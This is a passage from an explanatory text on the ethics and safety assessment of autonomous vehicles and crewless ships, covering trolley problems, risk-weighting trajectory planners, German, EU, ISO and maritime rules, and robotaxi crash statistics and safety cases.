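The most famous of these choices comes from the trolley problem, though few engineers will ever have to program it. A runaway trolley is about to kill several people, and a bystander can divert it onto another track, where it will kill one. The Moral Machine, an online game whose results Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, replaced the trolley with a driverless car whose brakes have failed. Players made about 40 million decisions, in ten languages, about who should die. On average they preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and Indonesia.

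*Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023), a review of the field, lists objections to using trolley problems: they are unlikely on real roads, they would be hard for a car to detect, and the car couldn't reliably control what happened next. A car about to hit somebody seldom has exactly two options, and its software can never predict with certainty that one of them will kill exactly one person. In Tempe, Uber's software kept changing its classification of the woman in front of the car, so it couldn't have applied a rule about sparing the young. Goodall (2020), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, adds that the trolley problem is so easy to attack that critics use it to dismiss all research on the ethics of automated driving.

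According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), the usual reply to the objection that trolley problems are improbable is that a car needs some response to any dilemma it could meet, even a rare one. Braking in a straight line is also a response. The philosopher Peter Königs makes a more modest case for trolley problems. According to *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet*, he agrees that they are too improbable to offer much moral guidance, but thinks they show where our instincts and prejudices lead us astray.

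Trolley cases also raise questions that remain when outcomes are uncertain, such as whether a risk to two people counts twice as much as the same risk to one, and whether a passenger counts as much as a pedestrian. Software that chooses how to pass a cyclist contains an answer to both, whether or not anybody wrote it down. A survey can't supply the answer. Many respondents would spare the young first, for example, but German law forbids cars to do so.

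### Choices on an ordinary street

Suppose a driverless car is passing a row of parked cars when a child steps out 12 metres ahead. If the car is travelling at 20 mph and brakes at 7 m/s² after 0.3 seconds, it stops more than three metres short of the child. At 30 mph, it hits the child at about 18 mph. Driving at the lower speed adds 15 seconds to the trip along a 400-metre street. Somebody has to decide whether to delay every passenger by that much on every such street, even though a child will hardly ever step out.

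Overtaking a cyclist is a similar choice, but it can also mean breaking a traffic rule. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, asked 18 experts about a car stuck behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. The passenger has an important meeting and the opposite lane is empty, but a solid double line forbids overtaking. The experts consistently put safety first but were more flexible about crossing the line. The framework built on their answers lets a car break a rule when obeying it would undermine something more important. Twelve of the 18 were academics, and the researchers recruited the first participants from their own professional networks, so cyclists might answer differently.

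Software trained only to make progress can drive inconsiderately. In a simulation from *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), a car without ethical constraints tried to squeeze past a cyclist on a two-lane road while the oncoming lane was congested. A version trained to limit the risk to others stayed behind the cyclist.

A car's position within its lane also matters. Menon and Alexander discuss a car between a lorry and a small car. If it keeps away from the lorry, as many human drivers do, it protects its own passenger but moves closer to the small car. If it instead keeps closer to the vehicle that better protects the people inside it, a crash may do less harm, but people who paid for a safer car face more risk because they bought it. By the same reasoning, a car would steer closer to a motorcyclist wearing a helmet than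 to one without.

Yielding is hard to get right because a car that waits at a crossing until nobody could step out will sometimes get stuck there, and drivers behind it may overtake dangerously. The range of conditions in which a car is designed to drive itself, called its operational design domain (ODD), also affects people who never ride in the car. A company that keeps its taxis off the road at dusk protects pedestrians but leaves people who finish work in the evening without a ride.

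### How a planner weighs risks

Goodall (2020) observes in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* that driving at any significant speed carries some risk, even with perfect sensors and hardware that never fails. A designer cannot eliminate this risk but can choose how much of it each person bears.

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents software that makes this choice explicitly. It defines the risk to a person as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. If a collision with a cyclist has a probability of 5 in a million and a harm of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the risk to the cyclist is 4 in a million.

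Their planner repeats four steps as it drives:

1. It generates many possible paths and calculates the risk that each poses to every road user nearby.
2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity. A path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk remains available only if there is nothing better.
3. It gives each path in the best available level a cost, made up of risk, travel time and discomfort. If no path is fully valid, only risk counts.
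4. It takes the path with the lowest cost.

The probabilities come from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. The harm estimate depends on the masses and speeds of both parties, the angle and area of impact, and whether a person is protected by a vehicle. Mass makes a large difference. If a 1.5-tonne car and a 15-tonne lorry collide head-on at 10 m/s each, the car's speed changes by about 18 m/s and the lorry's by less than 2 m/s. The model deliberately ignores age and gender, and it also leaves out damage to property.

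The risk part of the cost combines four terms:

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Total risk | The average risk to all road users |
| Equality | The average difference between any two road users' risks |
| Worst-off | The greatest harm that any possible collision could do, whatever its probability |
| Responsibility | A deduction for the risk to people who are themselves responsible for it |

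Each term has a weight, and the deduction has the same weight as total risk. The deduction can never cancel a person's risk completely, so the car always has some reason to avoid them.

The responsibility term is the most doubtful. Geisslinger and colleagues want it partly to discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of cars they know will stop. But a six-year-old who runs after a ball may break the same traffic rule, and because the model doesn't take age into account, it can't make the allowance for her that a human driver would. Geisslinger and colleagues concede a similar point about someone who runs into the road to escape a pursuer.

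They tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios against a "selfish" planner, which minimises only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which ignores risk. They looked at the 100 highest risks for each group. Their planner kept the car's own risk close to that of the selfish planner while greatly reducing the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. The comparison matters because passengers have a reason to prefer a car that protects them whatever the risk to others, and manufacturers have a reason to sell them one.

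The simulated crashes supported this result less clearly, because there were few of them and the two planners caused similar total harm to road users outside the car. The simulated road users couldn't react to the car. The tests also left out the responsibility term, and their equal weights were only an example. In February 2023 the planner had run only in simulation, and the team was planning road tests, according to its university, the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2023).

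Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that the Munich planner calculates everyone's risk from the car's point of view. A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may predict exactly where both vehicles will be in two seconds, but the other driver doesn't know it is there, so the manoeuvre is riskier for her than the car calculates. They also claim that the planner ignores differences in how badly a crash would hurt each party. This seems wrong, since its harm estimate depends on mass and protection.

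One study ran 683 simulated scenarios with a planner that could count the car's own risk, the risk as others would estimate it, or both equally. Compared with counting only the car's own risk, counting both raised the car's risk score by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and cut the score for each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. Counting only other people's risk produced the highest overall risk of the three, because the car exposed itself too much. In one merging scenario, the car that counted both took a narrow gap when others could predict its movements well, and otherwise dropped back to a wider one.

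These simulated road users didn't react either, and the researchers set by hand how uncertain the road users were about the car. The percentages describe estimated risk, not deaths or injuries.

### One cyclist, two answers

Suppose an autonomous car is about to pass a cyclist on a narrow road while another car approaches. The autonomous car can stay in its lane and pass close to the cyclist, or move over towards the oncoming car. The illustrative figures below give the risks as chances in a million.

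| | Stay in lane | Move over |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 4 | 1 |
| Passenger | 0 | 2 |
| Oncoming driver | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 5 |
| Highest individual risk | 4 | 2 |
| Average difference between two people | 2.7 | 0.7 |

The car should stay in its lane if the aim is to minimise total risk, but move over if the aim is to minimise the highest risk to any one person, because nobody then bears a risk above 2. Moving over also spreads the risk more equally. If a planner like the one from Munich counted only total risk and equality, it would move over once equality had more than a sixth of the weight of total risk. An engineer could therefore change the car's decision by setting the relative weight of equality to 0.2 instead of 0.1.

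"Worst-off" is also ambiguous. The Munich planner's term is based on the greatest possible harm rather than the greatest risk. If the car stays in its lane, the worst outcome is a collision with the cyclist, with a harm of, say, 0.8. If it moves over, the worst outcome is a head-on crash, with a harm of 0.9 but a probability of only about 2.2 in a million. The term therefore favours staying in the lane, even though this leaves the cyclist with the highest risk of anyone. A company using either rule could truthfully advertise that its cars give priority to the worst-off.

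Menon and Alexander hold that moving risk from some people to others needs a justification even if the total risk falls, and here it rises. The passenger's share seems the easiest to justify, because she gets the ride. Neither the oncoming driver nor the cyclist benefits from the ride, but the cyclist has no car body to protect her and puts other people at little risk. The case for moving over therefore rests on more than the numbers in the table, and a planner that uses only numbers can't take account of these other reasons unless somebody builds them into the weights.

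Designers can disagree about how to divide a safety improvement fairly between groups. Suppose cyclists bear 10 units of risk and passengers bear 4, and engineers can remove four units in all. They could take two from each group, leaving 8 and 2, or take all four from the cyclists, leaving 6 and 4. The total risk is 10 either way. Menon and Alexander call the first approach "fairness in improvement" and the second "fairness in outcome".

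The car may also be able to wait behind the cyclist until the oncoming car has passed. Waiting reduces all three risks to nearly nothing and delays the passenger by ten seconds. Many apparent conflicts between two people's safety are actually trade-offs between one person's safety and another's time, so the planner's weight for travel time may matter more than anything in the table.

### One trip or the whole fleet?

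Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, imagines a self-driving car approaching a person stumbling at the roadside. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3 per cent chance of killing him. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that a car coming up behind will crash into it, killing that car's two occupants. The expected number of deaths is 0.003 for staying and 0.002 for changing lanes.

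Software that minimises expected deaths would change lanes. Thoma thinks many people, even after careful thought, would stay in lane to rule out killing two people, and she considers this neither irrational nor immoral. But if a designer has to settle 100,000 such cases at once, staying in lane would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200. By a rough calculation, the chance that changing lanes would turn out worse overall is well under one in a thousand, so insisting on staying in lane seems unreasonable.

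The underlying question is whether a car makes decisions on behalf of the individual who would otherwise be driving, or on behalf of the designer or regulator who controls thousands of cars. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem.

There are good reasons to take the individual owner's side. The owner may be sitting in the car when it kills someone and will have to live with the memory. Reasonable people also differ about risk, and some philosophers would let each owner choose her car's ethical settings. But every owner might then choose a selfish setting, although all would be safer if nobody did. This problem doesn't arise in Thoma's lane case, because no car's choice affects the odds for any other. A cautious owner there would reject the choice made for the whole fleet, even knowing its overall benefit.

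However, designers do make all the decisions at once. To program each car as a cautious individual would drive it, they would have to ignore about 100 extra deaths. This argument seems decisive for robotaxis, because the passenger neither owns the car nor chooses its settings. The argument is less clear for private cars. Thoma also sees a problem with the idea that designers and users share responsibility. If the right program depends on whose point of view one takes, one of them will have to answer for a choice that was not justified from their own.

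Thoma's example deliberately leaves out a weakness in the fleet's point of view by assuming that the probabilities are exact and the cases independent. If the software underestimates how fast cars approach from behind, and the true chance of a crash is 0.2 per cent, changing lanes would kill about 400 people, 100 more than staying. A fleet would repeat this error everywhere until somebody noticed, whereas a human driver's misjudgement affects one road. A regulator could therefore accept Thoma's arithmetic and still want the software to be cautious wherever its estimates are poor.

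### Rules from Germany, the EU and ISO

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. Protecting human life has priority over protecting animals or property. When an accident can't be avoided, a car must not distinguish between people by age, gender or physical or mental condition. It also must not offset one victim against another, although the commission thought that programming cars in general to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. People who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who aren't involved. The commission also doubted that anyone could write an ethically unquestionable standard for life-and-death dilemmas.

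Only part of this became law in 2021. The German Road Traffic Act requires a driverless car's accident-avoidance system to prevent and reduce damage, to give human life the highest priority, and not to weigh lives by personal characteristics if it can't avoid endangering one person or another. The Act has no rule on whether a car may endanger one person to save several, the choice posed in the trolley problem. It also omits the rule about people who aren't involved.

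The German rules on dilemmas give little guidance about the cyclist on the narrow road, because nobody there has to be hurt. An EU expert group's 2020 recommendations are more useful. As Geisslinger and colleagues explain, the group treats dilemmas as an extreme case of managing risk, and wants pedestrians and cyclists to be protected about as well as other road users. In the cyclist's case, that favours moving over or waiting. Suryana and colleagues criticise the group's advice on dilemmas for assuming that a crash is unavoidable, which leaves everyday conflicts unaddressed. The recommendations also aren't binding and don't specify weights.

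ISO 39003, published by the International Organization for Standardization in 2023, gives manufacturers guidance on ethical considerations when they design how a car makes decisions. It doesn't prescribe the technical method or what the car should decide. Two manufacturers could both follow it and still build cars that act differently in the same situation, with one staying in its lane and the other moving over, but each manufacturer should be able to explain why its car acts as it does.

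### Give way, stand on and good seamanship

Shipping already has detailed rules about which ship should give way. When ships are in sight of one another, COLREG generally requires one to give way and the other to stand on, which means keeping its course and speed.

| Situation | Who has to act |
|---|---|
| One ship overtakes another | The overtaking ship |
| Two power-driven ships meet head-on | Both, by turning to starboard |
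| Two power-driven ships cross | The ship with the other on its starboard side |
| A power-driven ship meets a vessel that is sailing or fishing | Normally the power-driven ship |
| Ships in fog can't see each other | Each of them; neither has a right to stand on |

The give-way ship must take early and substantial action so that the other ship can see what it is doing. The stand-on ship must hold its course, even towards a possible collision, so that the give-way ship can predict its movements. It may act as soon as it becomes apparent that the other ship isn't giving way, and it must act once the other ship can no longer prevent the collision alone. In a crossing, it should if possible avoid turning to port for a ship on its port side, since that ship is likely to turn towards the same water.

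In the earlier example, two ships were five miles apart and 20 minutes from a collision. The westbound ship is supposed to hold its course and speed. An officer on its bridge might notice that the northbound ship has altered course slightly, or that it is a ferry that always turns late here. Software needs some threshold for when to stop waiting for the other ship to turn. If it stops waiting at three miles, it has 12 minutes left but may turn just as the other ship finally does. If it waits until one mile, it has only four minutes.

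The COLREG rules are also written for pairs of ships. Suppose a ferry is crossing from a ship's starboard side and a coaster from its port side. The ship must give way to the ferry but keep its course and speed for the coaster. It can't do both, and the rules don't rank the two duties. An experienced officer would probably have slowed down before either vessel came close.

Under Rule 2 of COLREG, following the other rules is no excuse for neglecting a precaution that the ordinary practice of seamen, or the special circumstances of the case, may require. The rule also allows a ship to depart from the rules when this is necessary to avoid immediate danger. A program that followed every other rule exactly could therefore still break COLREG. This is a difficult case of the semantic gap, because the regulation requires precautions that nobody has listed.

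Designers can write some ethical choices as explicit rules, such as giving a wide berth to a dinghy whose crew may not be looking. They can also train software on the recorded tracks of real ships, but these tracks show what officers did but not why, and some come from careless officers. Alternatively, they can set large safety margins everywhere. A ship that kept two miles away from all others would rarely need fine judgement, but it couldn't get through the Dover Strait, and its constant detours would make its movements hard to predict.

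The MASS Code leaves this problem to designers. It calls for action that complies with COLREG and doesn't create another intolerable risk. IMO also states in the Code that an autonomous ship has no privilege over conventional ships, so designers can't count on fishing boats to keep clear of a ship whose software handles them badly.

### Where a vehicle stops

A fallback state also distributes risk. When a driverless car stops in a lane because it can't interpret the road ahead, its passenger is usually safer than if it had carried on, but the danger shifts to drivers behind it and to anyone waiting for an ambulance that can't get past. In 2023 San Francisco's fire department complained repeatedly about robotaxis obstructing its crews. A company that counts only collisions will miss the harm to a patient whose ambulance was delayed.

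After a collision, pulling over can do more harm than stopping in the lane. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which braked but hit her too. The taxi then tried to pull over, as its designers intended after some kinds of collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. The engineering firm Exponent, investigating for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. Pulling over keeps the lane clear, but it is safe only if the software has established that nobody is underneath the car. If it can't rule that out, blocking the lane is clearly less harmful.

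A ship has no equivalent of the roadside, because wind and current carry it along when its engines stop. At a drift of two knots, a ship six miles from rocks would reach them in three hours, while one in a channel a quarter of a mile from the bank would reach it in less than eight minutes. A ship can anchor, but only in fairly shallow water, and the anchor may damage a cable on the seabed. It can hold its position with its engines if they still work. It can also signal that it is "not under command", meaning that it can't manoeuvre and other ships must keep clear. A drifting ship also can't go to the aid of people who need rescuing.

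The MASS Code allows for several fallback states. Depending on the risk assessment, more than one independent state should be available at any time. Designers should be able to test how the ship enters and leaves each one. If a ship can't stay within a fallback state, contingency plans apply.

The designers still have to rank the options. Suppose a crewless ship's engine overheats while it is crossing a ferry route. Shutting the engine down would protect it but leave the ship drifting among the ferries. Running it for another 15 minutes would get the ship clear of the route but might ruin the engine. The Code mentions both the ship's own condition and the danger to others, but doesn't explicitly rank them. An ordinary engine protection system shuts the engine down automatically, because its designers assumed that an engineer on board could override it. On a crewless ship, keeping that setting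 puts ferry passengers at risk to spare the owner the cost of engine repairs.

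## How safe must a system be before it may decide alone?

No vehicle is perfectly safe, so before a government allows a driverless taxi or certifies a crewless ship, it has to decide how much danger it will accept. Four criteria are in common use, and the same vehicle can meet one and fail another.

### Four yardsticks

The simplest standard is the average human driver. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so a system can beat it and still make mistakes that a sober, attentive driver wouldn't. Britain chose a stricter standard in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and the roads safer than they would be without such cars.

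British health and safety law instead compares a risk with the cost of reducing it. An employer has to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adopting every safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Britain's Health and Safety Executive also sets an upper limit, generally treating a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable for members of the public. American road traffic would exceed that limit. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts road deaths in 2025 at 36,640, or about one for every 9,300 Americans.

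Suppose the average driver in some country kills one person per 100 million miles, and careful, competent drivers kill 0.5. Three self-driving systems could then fare as follows:

| Deaths per 100 million miles | Affordable improvement left? | Better than average | Careful and competent | ALARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | No | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 0.4 | Yes | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 1.1 | No | Fail | Fail | Pass, if below the ceiling |

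The British test also applies to single mistakes. In the earlier motorway example, a car at 108 km/h came upon a stopped vehicle 90 metres ahead. A careful driver who needed 1.2 seconds to start braking would hit it, while software that needed 0.3 seconds could stop in time. If the software also took 1.2 seconds, its manufacturer could say that no careful human would have done better, and the British test would probably excuse it. Under ALARP, the manufacturer would have to explain why it hadn't made the software faster.

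It is also hard to specify what a careful driver does. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, point out that careful behaviour is easier to specify for nuclear plant operators, who are highly trained and follow written procedures, than for drivers, who vary with age, experience and country. UN Regulation 157 deals with this by including a model of a careful human driver that assessors can compare with an automated lane keeping system.

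IMO's MASS Code calls for the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship". It doesn't specify whether that means a new ferry or a 30-year-old bulk carrier. On its own, this standard would let a crewless ship be as dangerous as existing ships even if a cheap software change would make it safer. The Code's chapter on risk assessment is stricter because it calls for designers to eliminate hazards wherever possible and mitigate the rest.

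### How many miles are enough?

Comparing a system with human drivers requires measuring how often it does harm, and deaths are too rare to measure quickly. If a system kills at a constant rate of r deaths per mile, and the deaths are independent, its chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). This chance falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3. A company whose cars have driven about 3/r miles without a death can therefore claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate is below r.

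| American death rate used | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.26 | 238 million |
| 2025 (projected) | 1.10 | 273 million |
| First half of 2026 (estimated) | 1.02 | 294 million |

NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, published on 10 November 2026, gives the newest rate. The 2025 rate is probably the better benchmark for now, because the newest one leaves out the second half of the year, which is usually deadlier. As human driving gets safer, a company needs more miles to show that its cars match it. The choice of place affects the distance even more. In 2025 the rate was 0.57 in Massachusetts, which would take 526 million miles to match, and 1.52 in Mississippi, which would take 197 million.

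These figures assume that nobody dies. At the 2025 rate, one death raises the requirement from 273 million miles to 431 million, and a second raises it to 572 million. A good system can easily fail the test through bad luck, since one that kills half as often as human drivers do has only a 22 per cent chance of covering 273 million miles without a death. By a rough calculation, a system that is 20 per cent safer than humans would need 5 to 6 billion miles to have an even chance of showing that it is safer. Waymo drives about 50 million miles a quarter, so covering that distance would take at least 25 years at its present pace, and the software would have changed many times by then.

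Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026 almost exactly match the figure for 2025. But Waymo doesn't claim to have passed this test. It says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't report deaths as a separate category. Its cars have also been involved in at least one fatal crash. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a row of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in one of the other vehicles.

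A crash like this can't simply be divided by Waymo's miles and compared with the national death rate. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has been in a crash after 100. Waymo counts how often its own cars are involved in crashes, so its rate should be compared with a human rate calculated the same way. In 2022 American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, and those crashes involved 3.3 vehicles. Comparing a driverless fleet's rate with the first figure would make the fleet look much worse than it is.

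### What the robotaxi data show

Injuries are common enough to compare between driverless cars and human drivers. The newest independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, driven in four cities between 2021 and 2024, with 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same places and years.

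Companies had to report even scrapes to the government, but people often don't report real crashes to the police, so the researchers had to judge which of the companies' crashes a reasonable person would have reported. For example, they included any crash in which an airbag deployed, but usually not one in which somebody complained of pain and then left. They kept 22 per cent of the 736 crashes that happened on public roads with the automation engaged. Sixty-four of these involved driverless Waymos, 68 per cent fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Crashes with injuries were 81 per cent rarer.

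Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, but the sample there was small.

The result depends partly on the researchers' judgement about which crashes people report. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint, used a language model to apply a similar test to the federal crash reports. The model classed 26.8 per cent of a comparable set of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with IIHS's 21.6 per cent. If the IIHS researchers had counted proportionally more Waymo crashes, the reduction would still have been large, at about 60 per cent instead of 68.

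*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers, covers 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. The company has since applied the same methods to all 271.3 million miles. It calculates its human baseline from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles on ordinary streets in the counties where it operates, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that go unreported.

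The company reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than this baseline. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction would be about 74 per cent. The table shows the number of injury crashes of each main type.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 |
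| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

Waymo's percentages imply about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, compared with 58 expected. Waymo leaves a crash out of this category if it can't get the police report in time, so the true number may be higher. But even six would be about 90 per cent fewer than expected.

Empty cars explain part of the difference. A Waymo on its way to pick someone up has no driver or passenger to injure, and Jang found that 52 per cent of driverless crashes involved an empty car. In the crashes serious enough to compare, somebody was injured in 28 per cent of those with a driverless car and 66 per cent of those with a human driver. The figure was 44 per cent for driverless cars with people inside, so empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the apparent gap. Waymo replies that it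 also counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. Crashes in which any airbag deployed were 82 per cent rarer, so empty seats probably do not explain most of the safety benefit.

Another problem is that robotaxis drive some miles empty. If a robotaxi drives two miles for every mile it carries a passenger, an 82 per cent reduction in crashes per mile becomes 64 per cent per passenger-carrying mile. That still compares well with a private car, but if the passenger would otherwise have taken a bus, the taxi may have added risk. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) makes this objection and cites a transport researcher's finding that drivers are killed at ten times the rate of public transport passengers. Waymo argues that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80 per cent before crashes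 rose overall. This calculation seems wrong. A car with a fifth of the human crash rate would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile it replaced to increase crashes. If it replaced no driving, every mile would add some risk.

Streetsblog also considers the average driver too low a standard. One way to raise it is to compare Waymo with people in newer cars, which have better safety features. In a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models, so the higher standard made little difference. Comparing Waymo with careful, competent drivers, the standard Britain has chosen, is much harder because nobody can calculate a reliable crash rate for them. Researchers can often tell from a police report whether a driver in a crash was drunk,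 but they don't know how many miles people drive sober and attentive. Waymo compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the danger, but only in individual situations.

These results cannot be applied to other companies, because only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source level 4 system, in simulation and on a test track. It showed 6 of the 14 driving competencies they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. A level 4 classification is therefore little evidence that a system is safe, and a test like this can expose a poor system before it injures anybody.

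Waymo's results also can't be applied to other roads. The company leaves freeways out of its comparison because it has driven too few miles on them. So when California barred Waymo's cars from freeways in November, hundreds of millions of miles on ordinary streets were weak evidence that the cars could handle a freeway construction zone.

### Who bears the risk that remains

A system can reduce total deaths while increasing the risk to some people. In a hypothetical city, crashes kill 60 people in cars and 40 pedestrians and cyclists each year. Driverless cars reduce deaths in cars to 20 but raise deaths among pedestrians and cyclists to 50. This saves 30 lives a year overall, but pedestrians and cyclists, who may never use a driverless car, face a 25 per cent higher risk of being killed.

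Menon and Alexander give the example of a car that has fewer collisions than a human driver but always hits the smaller pedestrian when it can't avoid hitting someone. They compare this with compulsory vaccination, which saves lives overall but harms a few vulnerable people. People who accept vaccination usually know about the side effects and have doctors who look out for them, whereas the smaller pedestrian doesn't know how the car chooses. Menon and Alexander suggest that certification should perhaps include an explanation of a vehicle's ethical behaviour.

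ALARP doesn't solve this problem, because engineers can make the total risk as low as reasonably practicable in several ways that put different people at risk. According to Menon and Alexander, much safety guidance outside the nuclear industry offers little help in choosing between these options.

In Waymo's figures, injury crashes fell by 93 per cent for pedestrians and 86 per cent for cyclists, so the company doesn't seem to have protected its passengers at their expense. The smallest improvement was in rear-end crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those expected with human drivers. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles hit a driverless car from behind about eight times as often as a driverless car hit the vehicle ahead. The drivers behind may not have been paying attention, but Jang's data can't fully rule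 out that the driverless cars surprise them, as Elish suspected Google's early ones did.

Smaller groups are harder to check. If wheelchair users made up one in 50 of the pedestrian injuries, human drivers would have injured about two of them over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's cars had injured none, that record would still be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a risk about 60 per cent higher than human drivers pose. A company that wants to know whether its software detects wheelchair users as reliably as other pedestrians has to test it on them, because waiting for enough injuries would be slow and wrong.

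Driverless cars also fail in new ways, partly because a whole fleet shares its software. Thieme and colleagues describe an evening in June 2022 when more than half a dozen robotaxis stopped in the same San Francisco street and blocked it for a couple of hours, until employees moved them by hand. Nobody was hurt, but the same failure during an evacuation could kill people. Menon and Alexander expect some problems to arise even when each car works properly. If each car chooses its own fastest route without regard to overall traffic, they may all choose the same one and cause a traffic jam.

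Some people would accept a higher risk now for the sake of a lower one later. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study, which found that putting cars on the road when they are slightly better than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones. Menon and Alexander recognise this reasoning but would use it only to refine other ways of balancing risks, with an explicit justification. The argument is most persuasive if early use makes the cars improve faster and nobody faces a higher risk in the meantime. If cyclists, for example, face a higher risk, those who die early are not the people the improved cars will save, and saving more people in ten years doesn't compensate them.

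### The safety case

Nobody can count enough deaths in advance to show that a system is safe, so engineers have to explain why they think it will be. They do this in a safety case, which must be backed by evidence and applies only to a stated use in a stated setting. Waymo uses its safety case to decide whether new software is safe enough to release, and later checks that decision against its crash figures.

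The argument starts with one claim and divides it into smaller ones until each is specific enough to test. For the taxi that mistook a man with a parasol for a road sign, part of it might have looked like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| The taxi is acceptably safe on these streets at dusk | The four claims below | Do they cover every important danger? |
| It detects pedestrians early enough | 40,000 test miles at dusk without a serious error | How many were driven towards a low sun? |
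| It brakes in time once it has detected them | Track tests at each permitted speed | Were any on a wet road? |
| It stops somewhere safe if its cameras are dazzled | Simulated camera failures | What if all the cameras are dazzled at once? |
| The company finds and corrects new errors | Procedure for reviewing near misses | Who can take the taxis off the road? |

The right-hand column is the most useful part of a safety case. Without it, a company can present 40,000 error-free miles as impressive. When the company cites those miles as evidence for a claim about pedestrians at dusk, a reviewer can ask how many pedestrians the taxi met and which direction the light came from. If the taxi drove only 300 of the miles towards a low sun, the claim has almost no support in the conditions in which the man was killed.

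The people who write the safety case usually want the system approved. Thieme and colleagues report a view from earlier workshops that technical specialists are naturally optimistic, which makes it harder for them to check their own systems. Ryan and colleagues write that engineers don't yet agree on good practice for making machine learning safe. The maker of an ordinary braking system can show that it followed an established standard, but the maker of software that recognises pedestrians has to argue that its methods were good enough. An outside reviewer therefore needs the expertise to disagree and the authority to delay the release.

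Ryan and colleagues note that after an accident, a court can also use a safety case to establish where the risk arose and whether people took reasonable care. This protects engineers who assessed the danger properly, but it could count against a manager who signed the case without reading the objections.

### From safety to ethics

A safety case might establish that the taxi will rarely hurt anyone, but leave open whether the company should run it. In 2023 Zoe Porter, Ibrahim Habli and two colleagues proposed a similar kind of argument for the wider claim that using a system in a particular setting is ethically acceptable. It rests on four principles:

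- **Beneficence:** the system benefits people.
- **Non-maleficence:** it doesn't cause them unjustified harm. The safety case belongs mainly here.
- **Respect for human autonomy:** people keep appropriate control over their own lives.
- **Justice:** benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed.

Transparency supports all four principles, because nobody can check the argument without information about the system. Justice brings the other three together, since it concerns how their results are shared out. Porter and her colleagues illustrated the approach with an imagined robotaxi service in a city centre.

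The justice branch of the argument for the taxi at dusk might begin with the claim that no group bears an unfair share of the risk. The company would list each affected group and record what it gains, what it risks and whether it has any say. Passengers get a shorter wait and choose to ride. Pedestrians may gain if the taxis replace worse drivers, but they can't opt out. Night-shift workers who use wheelchairs might gain nothing if the taxis have no ramp, and they would still have to cross the road in front of the taxis.

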